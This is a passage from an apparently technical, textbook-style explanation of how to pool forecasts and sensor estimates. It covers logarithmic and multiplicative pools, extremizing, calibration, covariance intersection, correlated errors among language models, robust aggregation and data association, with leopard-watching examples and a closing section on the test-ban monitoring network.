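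The logarithmic pool satisfies unanimity and external Bayesianity. External Bayesianity means that when everyone receives the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose two observers put the probability that a leopard is near at 10% and 50%, and then both learn something nine times as probable if it is near as if it isn't. The linear pool gives 70% if they update first and 79% if they pool first. The logarithmic pool gives 75% either way. Dietrich and List warn that a pool without this property lets someone influence the result by choosing when to disclose a fact. Some other pools also satisfy both axioms. According to Koliander and colleagues, for continuous quantities only the logarithmic pools remain if the pooled value at each point must also depend only on the reported values there, apart from rescaling.

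Individualwise Bayesianity requires that evidence received by only one observer have the same effect whether that observer uses it before pooling or the whole group uses it afterwards. The logarithmic pool violates this axiom. If one of two equally weighted observers learns something that multiplies the odds by nine, the pooled odds rise only by a factor of three, the square root of nine. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy the axiom. Such a pool must also divide out the observers' shared prior if it is to return that prior when none of them has learned anything.

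Counting axioms is a poor way to choose a pool. Dictatorship, which copies one observer and ignores the rest, satisfies ten of the twelve axioms that Koliander and colleagues list, more than any other pool. Dietrich and List instead recommend the logarithmic pool for people who interpret the same information differently, and the multiplicative pool for people with separate information. Many real groups fall between these two cases because their members share only some of their evidence. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth.

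Engineers also have to consider which mistakes their sensors make. Koliander and colleagues report that in target tracking, the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to missed detections and the linear pool to false alarms. If two sensors give a 50% chance of a target and a third misses it and gives 0.01%, the linear pool gives 33% and the logarithmic pool 4%. If two sensors give 0.01% and a false alarm makes the third report 50%, the linear pool still gives 17%, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.2%.

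### Extremizing

A combiner may have only the forecasts, with no idea how much evidence the forecasters share. A common remedy is extremizing, which averages the forecasts and then pushes the average further out. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, one version is

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p=\operatorname{logit}p_0+d\,\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i\operatorname{logit}p_i-\operatorname{logit}p_0\Big)$$

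where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, $n$ is the number of forecasters and $d$ is the extremizing factor. With $d=1$ this is the equally weighted logarithmic pool, and with $d=n$ it is the multiplicative pool. The right factor therefore depends on how much of the evidence is separate. For the print and the baboons, the log-odds are −2.2 for the prior and 0 for both reports. A factor of 2 gives +2.2, which is the correct 90%.

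Many forecasters push the average away from 50% instead, which would leave two reports of 50% at 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that the adjustment should be measured from the base rate, the prior in the formula above. Sometimes the average should move closer to the base rate. If the base rate is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence say 2% and 40%, their average is 21%, but multiplying out the evidence gives 11%. On several public data sets, the paper's method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when the forecasts were on both sides of the base rate.

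Averaged forecasts tend to end up too close to 50%, and there are two usual explanations. One is that each forecaster lacks some of the others' information. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal, because it isn't consistent with any set of information about the outcome. The other is that probabilities are bounded. A forecaster who should say 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* notes that the median avoids the second problem, and that averaging log-odds arguably does too.

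Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an extremizing factor that would do reasonably well in the worst case when the overlap between experts' information is unknown. They assume that the combiner knows the prior and that the experts' signals have diminishing returns, which rules out cases like the matching lights. They measure each method against the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees half of that improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing the average guarantees 76%. With seven experts, averaging guarantees 25% and extremizing 31%.

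Their factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. In their example, the American economy has grown by an average of 3% a year, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The forecasts average 1.3%, and moving that average 1.73 times as far from 3% would give 0.1%. The factor is a compromise, since the right one is 1 if the experts all have the same information and much larger if their information is independent.

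### When extremizing overshoots

Developers of AI forecasters have borrowed this number. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used a system built on language models to make ten forecasts for each question. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Single forecasts scored 0.1182 on average, and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. Multiplying the log-odds of the mean by √3 lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

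When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to the average forecasts of a different AI system, the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The worst-case guarantee covers neither experiment, because Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor for moving numerical estimates away from a known prior, and both experiments moved log-odds away from 50%. Ten runs of one system are also hardly independent. Alur and colleagues think the correction helped because language models hedge, giving 60% where 85% would be right. If so, it should help less with a model that hedges less.

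The correction's possible gain and loss are similar in size. It turns 70% into 81%. If 85% was right, this improves the expected Brier score by 0.021, but if 70% was right, it makes the score worse by 0.013. As Alur and colleagues point out, the correction also moves any forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.

They also had a language model combine the ten forecasts. When it read them and made its own final estimate, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better, scoring 0.1125, when it identified what the forecasters disagreed about, searched for the answers, and changed the mean only if it was highly confident.

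### Learning weights from known outcomes

If the outcomes eventually become known, the combiner can estimate the weights instead of assuming them. A first check is calibration, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability and comparing the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If an observer's 70% forecasts come true only 55% of the time, the gap for that bin is 15 percentage points.

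The combiner can then correct the observer's future reports. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\operatorname{logit}p_{\text{corrected}}=a\operatorname{logit}p+b$$

An $a$ above 1 makes underconfident forecasts more extreme, an $a$ below 1 makes overconfident ones less extreme, and $b$ corrects a general bias towards yes or no. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of √3 is the same formula with $a$ fixed in advance and $b$ set to zero.

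An observer can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who says 10% every night is perfectly calibrated about the leopard but tells the camp nothing new. Pooling reports from calibrated observers can also produce a miscalibrated forecast. In the example of the print and the baboons, each lookout's 50% reports come true half the time, but on nights when both say 50%, the leopard is there nine times in ten. So the combiner should check the calibration of the pooled forecast as well as the individual ones.

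Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters. For each pair, they fitted two weights to about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted sum was at least as accurate as both forecasters in 95.7% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for the plain mean. The weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. However, recalibrating the individual forecasters could not generally explain the improvement. Adding a third, fourth or fifth forecaster brought little benefit.

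These figures may somewhat overstate performance. In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues split the data by subquestion, so the weights could be fitted on "Will it rain in both cities?" and tested on "Will it rain in City A but not in City B?" *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its Platt scaling, where forecasts for other dates of the same question stayed in the training data. Keeping all the forecasts for a question on the same side of the split would give a fairer test.

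The combiner can also adjust the weights as outcomes arrive. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, analyse a simple rule for doing this when the combiner pools forecasts in a way that matches how it scores them. They show that after $T$ questions, the rule's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the average excess loss per question shrinks towards zero.

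### Correcting weather instruments

Weather forecasters have to estimate the reliability of their sources without ever learning the exact truth, such as the temperature at every height above the Pacific. According to Neyman, their models use millions of observations from balloons, radars, satellites, buoys, aircraft and volunteers, and some of the equipment may be miscalibrated. Forecasters therefore compare each instrument's readings with a short-range forecast for the same place and time. If a satellite sensor reads 1.5 degrees warmer than the forecasts on average, they can subtract that difference, or let the system estimate the sensor's bias together with the weather.

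The forecast may also be biased. Suppose a sensor reads 1.5 degrees warmer than the forecast, but the model runs 0.5 degrees too cold. The sensor's real error is then only 1 degree, and subtracting 1.5 would leave its readings 0.5 degrees too cold, like the model. Forecasters therefore leave some trusted observations uncorrected, such as those from good weather balloons, to anchor the rest.

### Learning reliability from agreement alone

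In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the true answers and the observers' reliability together, without any known answers to start from. Their method alternates between using the current reliabilities to estimate the answers and using those answers to re-estimate the reliabilities. The full version estimates how often each observer gives each answer for each true state, and how common each state is. A simpler version, in which each observer has a single accuracy and both answers are equally common, is enough to show how the method works.

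Suppose A, B and C each look at 100 photographs from a camera trap and say whether each one shows a leopard. All three agree on 47 photographs. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 21 and C on the remaining 21. If we start by treating the majority as right, A was right 89 times and B and C 79 times each.

We can now use these accuracies to reconsider the answers. A's odds of being right are 89:11, or about 8.1, and B's and C's are each 79:21, or about 3.8. On the 11 photographs where B and C outvote A, the evidence for the majority is 3.8 × 3.8, or about 14.2, against 8.1 for A, so the majority has only a 64% chance of being right. On the 42 photographs where B or C is outvoted, the majority's chance is 89%, and where all three agree, it is 99%.

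The method then re-estimates the accuracies by giving each observer partial credit. A gets 0.36 of a point for each photograph on which it stood alone, 0.89 for each of the 42 and 0.99 for each of the 47, for a total of 88 points. B and C fall from 79 to 75, which completes the first round. The majority's chance of being right against A falls to 54% in the second round and just below 50% in the third. The accuracies settle at 95% for A and 70% for B and C. At those accuracies, A has a 78% chance of being right when it disagrees with both of the others.

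The agreement rates explain how this is possible. If errors are independent, two observers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree at a rate that satisfies

$$2\times\text{agreement}-1=(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

A agrees with B on 68 photographs and with C on 68, while B and C agree on only 58. These three agreement rates are enough to work out the observers' accuracies, which are 95% for A and 70% each for B and C. Accuracies of 5%, 30% and 30% would fit equally well, with every answer reversed, so we have to assume that the observers are generally better than chance. Two observers would not be enough, because a single agreement rate doesn't show which of them made the errors.

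Computer scientists use the term "truth discovery" for a wider family of methods that build on the same idea and are often used to resolve conflicting claims on websites. For numerical claims, a typical method weights each source by how close its past claims were to the current consensus, then recalculates the consensus.

The method depends on the errors being independent. Suppose A is still right 95% of the time and B and C 70%, but B and C learned from the same faulty field guide and make exactly the same mistakes. They agree on all 100 photographs, and A agrees with them on 68. The method therefore estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A only 68%. On the 32 photographs where A disagrees, it always picks B and C's answer, although A is right on about 28 of them. More photographs would only increase the confidence of these wrong estimates.

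Photographs with known answers would expose the problem. B and C would make about six mistakes on 20 of them, so they can't be perfectly accurate. Known answers are also the only way to check an observer whose view nobody shares. If no other lookout can see the thorn, there are no other reports against which to judge the thorn watcher's accuracy.

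## Reports that share information or errors

Most of the formulas so far assume that observers' errors are independent. Errors stop being independent when observers share evidence or when something misleads several of them in the same way. Observers can record what they have sent each other, but a common cause of error often goes unnoticed until the combined estimate turns out to be wrong.

### Evidence that comes back

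Suppose lookouts A and B have each measured the distance to a leopard, with independent errors that each have a variance of 4 square metres. A sends its estimate to B. B adds the two precisions, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and correctly states a variance of 2. B then sends the merged estimate back. If A treats it as independent information, A adds its own 0.25 to B's 0.5 and claims a variance of 1/0.75, or 1.33, although neither lookout has taken a new measurement.

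A's estimate has also got worse. B gave the two readings equal weight, but A has now counted its own reading twice and B's once, so its weights are two thirds and one third. The real variance is (4/9 + 1/9) × 4, or 2.22, so A would have done better to copy B's answer, which has a variance of 2.

If they keep sending the merged estimate back and forth, each new precision is the sum of the previous two. The claimed variance falls from 2 to 1.33, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.31, and after ten messages it is 0.028. The estimate settles at 62% of A's reading plus 38% of B's, which has a real variance of 2.11. The lookouts therefore claim a typical error of 17 centimetres when the real one is about 1.45 metres.

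This is the same fault as the echo chamber among agents that share posteriors, and it makes the lookouts slow to correct a mistake. A new independent reading with a variance of 4 should get a third of the weight, but after ten messages the lookouts would give it less than 1%.

### Tags and channel filters

The most exact remedy is to tag each piece of evidence with its origin. B sends "A's reading from 18:00 and B's reading from 18:00", with both values, instead of a merged estimate. A recognises its own reading, discards it and adds only B's. This works however many routes a message takes, but the messages grow with every observer and every new reading. The tag has to name the source of the evidence, not just the sender. If ten AI agents each summarise the same news article, the summaries need to be tagged with the article's title, because the agents' names alone would make them look like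 ten independent reports.

A channel filter needs less bookkeeping. For each neighbour, an observer keeps a record of the information they both already have and subtracts it from whatever that neighbour sends. After sending its first message to B, A records a precision of 0.25 for that link. When B's merged estimate arrives, A computes 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is a variance of 2. The record for the link rises to 0.5, so further exchanges change nothing. A does the same with the products of precision and estimate, which corrects the estimate too. For beliefs about a list of states, the observer instead divides out everything the two neighbours have already exchanged, as the officer divided out the camp's shared prior.

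The channel filter fails if information can return by another route. Suppose a third lookout, C, also has an independent estimate with a variance of 4. A tells B, B merges and tells C, and C merges and tells A. C's message has a precision of 0.75, a third of which came from A. But A has never sent C anything directly, so it subtracts nothing and calculates a precision of 1, although the group's combined evidence only has a precision of 0.75. Channel filters therefore suit networks with only one route between any two observers, but losing one link in such a network cuts the group in two.

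### Covariance intersection

If nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, the combiner can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. For two estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ with covariances $P_1$ and $P_2$, it gives

$$P^{-1}=\omega P_1^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1},\qquad \hat x=P\left(\omega P_1^{-1}\hat x_1+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\hat x_2\right)$$

where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1. The combiner chooses the $\omega$ that makes $P$ smallest by some measure, such as the sum of the variances. Inverse-variance weighting would add the two precisions in full, whereas here the weights add up to one, so repeating the same evidence can't increase the total. When the beliefs are bell curves, this is the logarithmic pool.

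With a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps only the better estimate. In the exchange between A and B, the best choice is to put all the weight on B's message, so A adopts B's estimate with the correct variance of 2, and further rounds change nothing. However, if A and B had merged their two original readings this way, the variance would have stayed at 4, although combining these independent readings should have reduced it to 2.

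Covariance intersection is more useful when observers are good at different things. Suppose one lookout's estimate of the leopard's position has a variance of 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south, another's has 1 and 4, and neither estimate's errors are correlated between the two axes. If each report gets a weight $\omega$ of one half, the precision on each axis is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, so the variance is 1.6. If the combiner assumed the two lookouts' errors were independent, the precision would be 1.25 and the variance 0.8.

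Both methods place the leopard at the same spot, because on each axis both give 80% of the weight to the lookout who is better there. They differ only in the uncertainty they calculate. If the errors are independent, the true variance is 0.8 in every direction, and covariance intersection gives 1.6, twice the true value. But if the errors are as strongly correlated as these covariances allow, the true variance along a diagonal, such as from south-west to north-east, can reach 1.6.

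Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, call such a result conservative. As long as neither observer understates its own covariance, its stated covariance is at least as large as the real one in every direction, whatever the correlation. They also report an earlier proof that no linear method can guarantee a smaller bound for two estimates whose correlation is unknown. The proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates.

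### Using partial knowledge of the overlap

Combiners usually know something about the correlation. A lookout's latest reading has its own measurement noise, which has nothing to do with anyone else's, even if the lookout's earlier belief came partly from others. Split covariance intersection uses this by dividing each covariance into a part $P_i^{(1)}$ that may be correlated with the other observer's errors and a part $P_i^{(2)}$ that is certainly independent:

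$$P^{-1}=\sum_i \omega_i\left(P_i^{(1)}+\omega_i P_i^{(2)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose two estimates of the same distance each have a variance of 4, of which 3 is independent noise. With equal weights, each term is 0.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.2, so the combined variance is 1/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5. This is exactly right for the worst case, in which the rest of the error is identical in both estimates, because averaging halves the independent part to 1.5 and leaves the other part at 1. Covariance intersection would have given 4.

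Cros and colleagues extend the method to errors with a known correlation. Observers tracking the same leopard all mispredict in the same way when it changes pace, and they may know how large this shared error is, even if they have lost track of who told whom what. Treating the shared error as part of the error with a known correlation gives a tighter bound. Cros and colleagues prove that their version gives the best possible bound for two estimates. Covariance intersection is the special case in which none of the error has a known correlation.

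Inverse covariance intersection instead assumes that both observers started from some common estimate and then added independent evidence. It adds the precisions and subtracts an allowance for the common part:

$$P^{-1}=P_1^{-1}+P_2^{-1}-\left(\omega P_1+(1-\omega)P_2\right)^{-1}$$

The subtraction serves the same purpose as in a channel filter, but the combiner uses a cautious limit because it has no record of what the observers share. The table compares the methods on the two position estimates above, using equal weights.

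| Method | Assumption about the errors | Stated variance on each axis |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | Independent | 0.8 |
| Inverse covariance intersection | One common estimate, otherwise independent | 1.18 |
| Split covariance intersection | Half of each variance is independent | 1.2 |
| Covariance intersection | None | 1.6 |

The tighter bounds are guaranteed only when their assumptions hold. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) show that the inverse method loses its guarantee when the observers overstate their covariances to be safe, when the combiner uses an estimate more than once, or when the tracked object moves. These limits rule out most of what the lookouts would want to do with the method. Covariance intersection keeps its guarantee when covariances are overstated. Ajgl and Straka also complain that engineers often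 write about "common information" and "data incest" without defining them properly.

They also tested the mirror-image assumption, that the two estimates share a common noise of unknown size. Knowing this did not improve the best guaranteed bound.

### Drones and floating containers

Ahmed and Frémont (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, used covariance intersection in a simulated search for containers adrift at sea. Three drones with stereo cameras tracked five containers and sent a surface vessel only the estimated position and covariance of each one. The vessel merged these estimates one after another. According to Ahmed and Frémont, it couldn't know how the estimates were correlated because the drones may share priors, see the same scene, use the same model of how containers drift, and relay each other's information.

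With ordinary covariance intersection, the merged positions had a median error of 3.52 metres, against 3.54 for a variant designed to tolerate faulty inputs. The difference was larger for the worst 5% of errors, which began at 6.8 metres with the ordinary version and 7.2 with the variant. Ahmed and Frémont didn't compare either version with plain inverse-variance weighting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the caution helped.

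The stated uncertainties also look much too small. On average they imply a typical error of about 0.4 metres in each direction, while the merged positions were off by about 4 metres. Bias is a likely reason, since the drones' own measurements were off by a median of 2 to 5 metres, depending on the container, but varied little around that. Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlation, but not against inputs whose stated errors are too small.

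### A hundred observers who count as five

Tags and channel filters can't help when observers each make their own measurement but their errors have a common cause. Suppose mist causes every rangefinder of a certain brand to overestimate distance. A hundred lookouts using that rangefinder will produce a hundred separate readings, but many of the errors will be in the same direction.

Let $N$ observers each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two observers' errors. The variance of their mean is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

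$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)r\big)$$

The mean of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent observers would have a variance of $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of observers:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.2, a hundred observers count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. Ten count as 3.6, so the other ninety add little more than one. The effective number stays below $1/r$, which is 5 here, however many observers there are, so five independent observers are better than any number of these. Choosing more varied observers usually helps more than adding similar ones. Ten observers with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3, more than the hundred with 0.2.

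If it is known which reports have correlated errors, a weighted mean can be more accurate than the plain mean. Suppose B and C always make the same error, and A's error is independent with the same variance, σ². Weights of a half for A and a quarter each for B and C give a variance of 0.5σ², compared with 0.56σ² for equal weights.

### Running one language model many times

A team of AI agents often consists of copies of a single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested such teams of up to 30 agents, using 13 open-weight models, all small by current standards. One task was Fermi estimation, in which the agents estimate an unfamiliar quantity to within an order of magnitude. Averaging seems ideal for this task because the guesses are often far off.

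Averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. The part of a model's error that was the same in every run of a given question made up about 87% of the squared error. Even an infinite team can remove only the other 13%, and since the square root of 0.87 is 0.93, the typical error can't fall by more than about 7%. In the formula above, $r$ is 0.87 and a team of any size counts as at most 1.15 observers.

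The share of answers within one order of magnitude rose from 31.6% for a single agent to 33.4% for 30 agents. In 57.3% of cases, at least one of the 30 agents was within that range, but averaging cannot identify which one.

Voting had a similar limit on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As a team grows, its vote converges on the model's most common answer, so voting corrects occasional mistakes but not those the model usually makes. Mixing different models helped with the Fermi problems, where a team of five outperformed each of its members. On the other questions, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one.

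### Different models, same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using models from different companies avoids shared errors. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Among the questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

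On Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But one pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

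More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture and size. Choosing the most accurate models for a team therefore tends to make it less diverse. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, because good models would all give the right answer to a mismarked question and all be marked wrong. The $r$ in the formula for the effective number would also depend on how often the models are wrong together, not just on how often their wrong answers agree.

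The same effect distorts evaluation when one model grades another's work. In Kim and colleagues' data, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, which is 19 fewer correct answers. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

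In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average of 74.6%, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. The researchers nevertheless conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The shared errors did remove more than half of the possible gain, since 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

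At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group knows nearly all the answers, but the figure is weak evidence for that. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

They also conclude that no way of combining the answers could recover the group's knowledge without outside help, but the only method they report is an equal vote. The four best models all scored above 85% and the two worst below 60%, so some known answers could be used to give the better models more weight. Learning the weights from agreement alone would be riskier, because models can agree by sharing errors, as the two observers with the same faulty field guide did.

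### What a combiner can guarantee

Sometimes the combiner has only two forecasts, with no tags, no past outcomes and no idea how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Robust forecast aggregation is the search for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret in this situation. Regret is the combiner's expected squared error minus that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how the pieces are related. It equals the average squared distance between their answers, so a regret of 0.0625 corresponds to a typical gap of 25 percentage points.

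Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so its regret is at most 0.25. Arieli and colleagues use the example of the two lights to prove that no rule can guarantee lower regret when the overlap is unrestricted.

Forecasts are still worth using. A calibrated forecast has an expected squared error of at most one quarter, the same guarantee as always answering 50%. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, so the plain average of calibrated forecasts has this guarantee too, and it will usually do far better than always answering 50%.

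Better guarantees are possible if the observers' evidence is independent given the state. The multiplicative pool would then give the right answer if the combiner knew the prior, but it doesn't. Arieli and colleagues suggest guessing that the prior is the average of the two forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 60%, the guess is 30.5% and the combined forecast is 3%, because a forecast of 1% must rest on strong evidence. This rule guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260, and adjusting the guess slightly lowers that to 0.0250.

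The plain average guarantees only 0.0625. Its worst case occurs when the prior is 50%, one observer has learned nothing and the other has learned the truth. The forecasts are then 50% and either 0% or 100%, so their average is always 25 percentage points from the truth. The rule that uses a guessed prior gets this case exactly right.

No rule can guarantee an average squared distance from the right answer of less than about 0.0225. Suppose the prior is equally likely to be 19% or 81%, and both observers report 50%. If the prior was 19%, each observer's independent evidence was enough to raise the probability to 50%, so together the evidence should raise it to 81%. By the same reasoning, the right answer is 19% if the prior was 81%. The reports are identical in both cases, so the combiner can do no better than 50%, which is 31 points off. In the example that gives the bound, this happens 24%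 of the time, and 0.24 times the square of 0.31 is about 0.0225.

The same limit applies if one observer knows everything the other knows and more, for instance because it overheard the other's report. Arieli and colleagues found a rule that reaches the limit in this case. It gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%, so it combines forecasts of 10% and 40% into 18%, whereas the plain average is 25%. Adopting the more extreme forecast has a worst-case regret of at least 0.071, which is higher than the plain average's.

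### Refinements in 2024 and 2026

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, used a computer to search for the best rule for combining forecasts from two observers with independent evidence. They treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses how the observers get their evidence and the other chooses the rule. The rule they found has a regret of 0.0226, close to the lowest possible. When both forecasts are near 10% or both near 90%, it gives a more extreme answer than the earlier rules did.

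The computer's rule is a large grid of numbers, but Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, found a short formula that does just as well:

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p=\alpha\,(\operatorname{logit}p_1+\operatorname{logit}p_2)$$

For two forecasts, this extremizes away from 50% by a factor of $2\alpha$. A suitable value of $\alpha$ guarantees a regret just below 0.0226.

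Chen and colleagues also studied a harder and more realistic problem, in which even perfect evidence doesn't settle the outcome. The state of the atmosphere today might determine only whether the chance of rain tomorrow is 30% or 80%, and the combiner doesn't know those two numbers. The best value of $\alpha$ is then 0.585, which turns two forecasts of 80% into 83.5%. That is an extremizing factor of 1.17, much less than the √3 that developers of AI forecasters have used. This value of $\alpha$ guarantees a regret of at most 0.0255, whereas the regret of the two rules that guess the prior rises to 0.030 and 0.031 on this problem.

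| What the combiner can assume about two observers | Plain average | Best rule found | Limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the overlap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One knows everything the other knows | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Independent evidence about the outcome | 0.0625 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| Independent evidence about the chance of the outcome | 0.0625 | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

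More observers don't improve the guarantee. Arieli and colleagues show that as the number of observers with independent evidence grows, the best possible worst-case regret rises back towards 0.25, because someone who knows the prior learns more from each extra forecast than the combiner does. Their lower bound is weak for small groups, since it is above zero only from around a thousand observers.

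One of their examples shows why the combiner needs to know how common an event is. Suppose a thousand lookouts each forecast whether a leopard is near, and about three quarters say 75% while the rest say 25%. If leopards come on half of all nights, this pattern can mean that one is near, because without a leopard only a quarter of the lookouts would say 75%. But if leopards come on 70% of nights, the same pattern can mean that there is no leopard, because with one nearby about 96% of the lookouts would say 75%. The combiner can settle which it is by checking the camp's record of past nights, but not by adding more lookouts.

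## Deciding which reports describe the same thing

All the rules for combining two reports assume both are about the same leopard. When there may be several leopards, the combiner first has to decide which reports describe the same one. Engineers call this data association, and getting it wrong can do more damage than choosing bad weights.

Suppose one leopard is 10 metres along the gully and another is at 30 metres. One lookout sees only the nearer leopard, the other sees only the farther one, and each reading has a variance of 4. If the combiner treats these as two readings of one leopard, inverse-variance weighting gives 20 metres with a variance of 2. The camp now believes there is a leopard at 20 metres, give or take 1.4, but both leopards are 10 metres from that spot.

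The combiner can detect this mistake because the gap between the readings is far too large for their variances. It can reject any match between readings more than, say, 9 metres apart, a limit engineers call a gate. A gate doesn't help when the wrong match fits as well as the right one.

### Two leopards, four crossings

Suppose the lookouts can judge only direction. They stand 100 metres apart on an east–west line, looking north. Both leopards are 40 metres north of the line, one 20 metres east of the western lookout and the other 80 metres east. Each lookout reports two bearings, and the four lines of sight cross at four points. Two of these points are where the leopards are. The other two, 25 and 100 metres north of the midpoint between the lookouts, are empty.

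If the combiner pairs the bearings wrongly, it places two leopards where there are none and misses the real ones. The fit doesn't reveal the mistake, because any two lines that cross do so at an exact point. Better compasses wouldn't correct the error and would make the camp more confident in the false locations.

A third lookout at the midpoint would distinguish the real leopards from the phantoms. Both phantoms are due north of the midpoint, whereas the real leopards are about 37 degrees to the left and right of north. Seeing nothing to the north would be as useful as seeing the two leopards.

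Trying every way of matching the reports soon becomes impractical. If three lookouts each see the same five leopards, there are 14,400 ways, and with ten leopards there are about 13 trillion. Missed leopards and false alarms add many more.

### A common clock and a common frame

Observers also need the same clock and the same coordinates. If a leopard walks 2 metres a minute and one lookout's watch is ten minutes fast, that lookout's reports will be 20 metres out, and the combiner may conclude that there are two animals. A compass that is 5 degrees off misplaces a leopard by about 9 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and by about 87 metres at a kilometre.

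The combiner can estimate such offsets from landmarks that both observers have certainly seen, such as a lone tree. Without a landmark, the problem is circular, because the combiner needs correct matches to align the observers' coordinates and needs aligned coordinates to find those matches.

Seismic waves from one earthquake can reach different stations many minutes apart, while arrivals in the same second usually come from different events. The combiner therefore has to subtract a predicted travel time from each arrival time before comparing them. *NET-VISA*, a 2013 paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth on detecting earthquakes and explosions, uses past events to estimate how early or late each type of wave tends to reach each station. It also uses existing corrections for stations whose direction readings are off. The fastest waves travel about 8 kilometres a second just below the crust,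 so an uncorrected timing error of one second can shift the estimated source by about 8 kilometres.

### The test ban's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It hasn't entered into force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, CTBTO, already runs the network meant to detect violations. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the stations were certified at the end of 2025.

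| Type of station | What it measures | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
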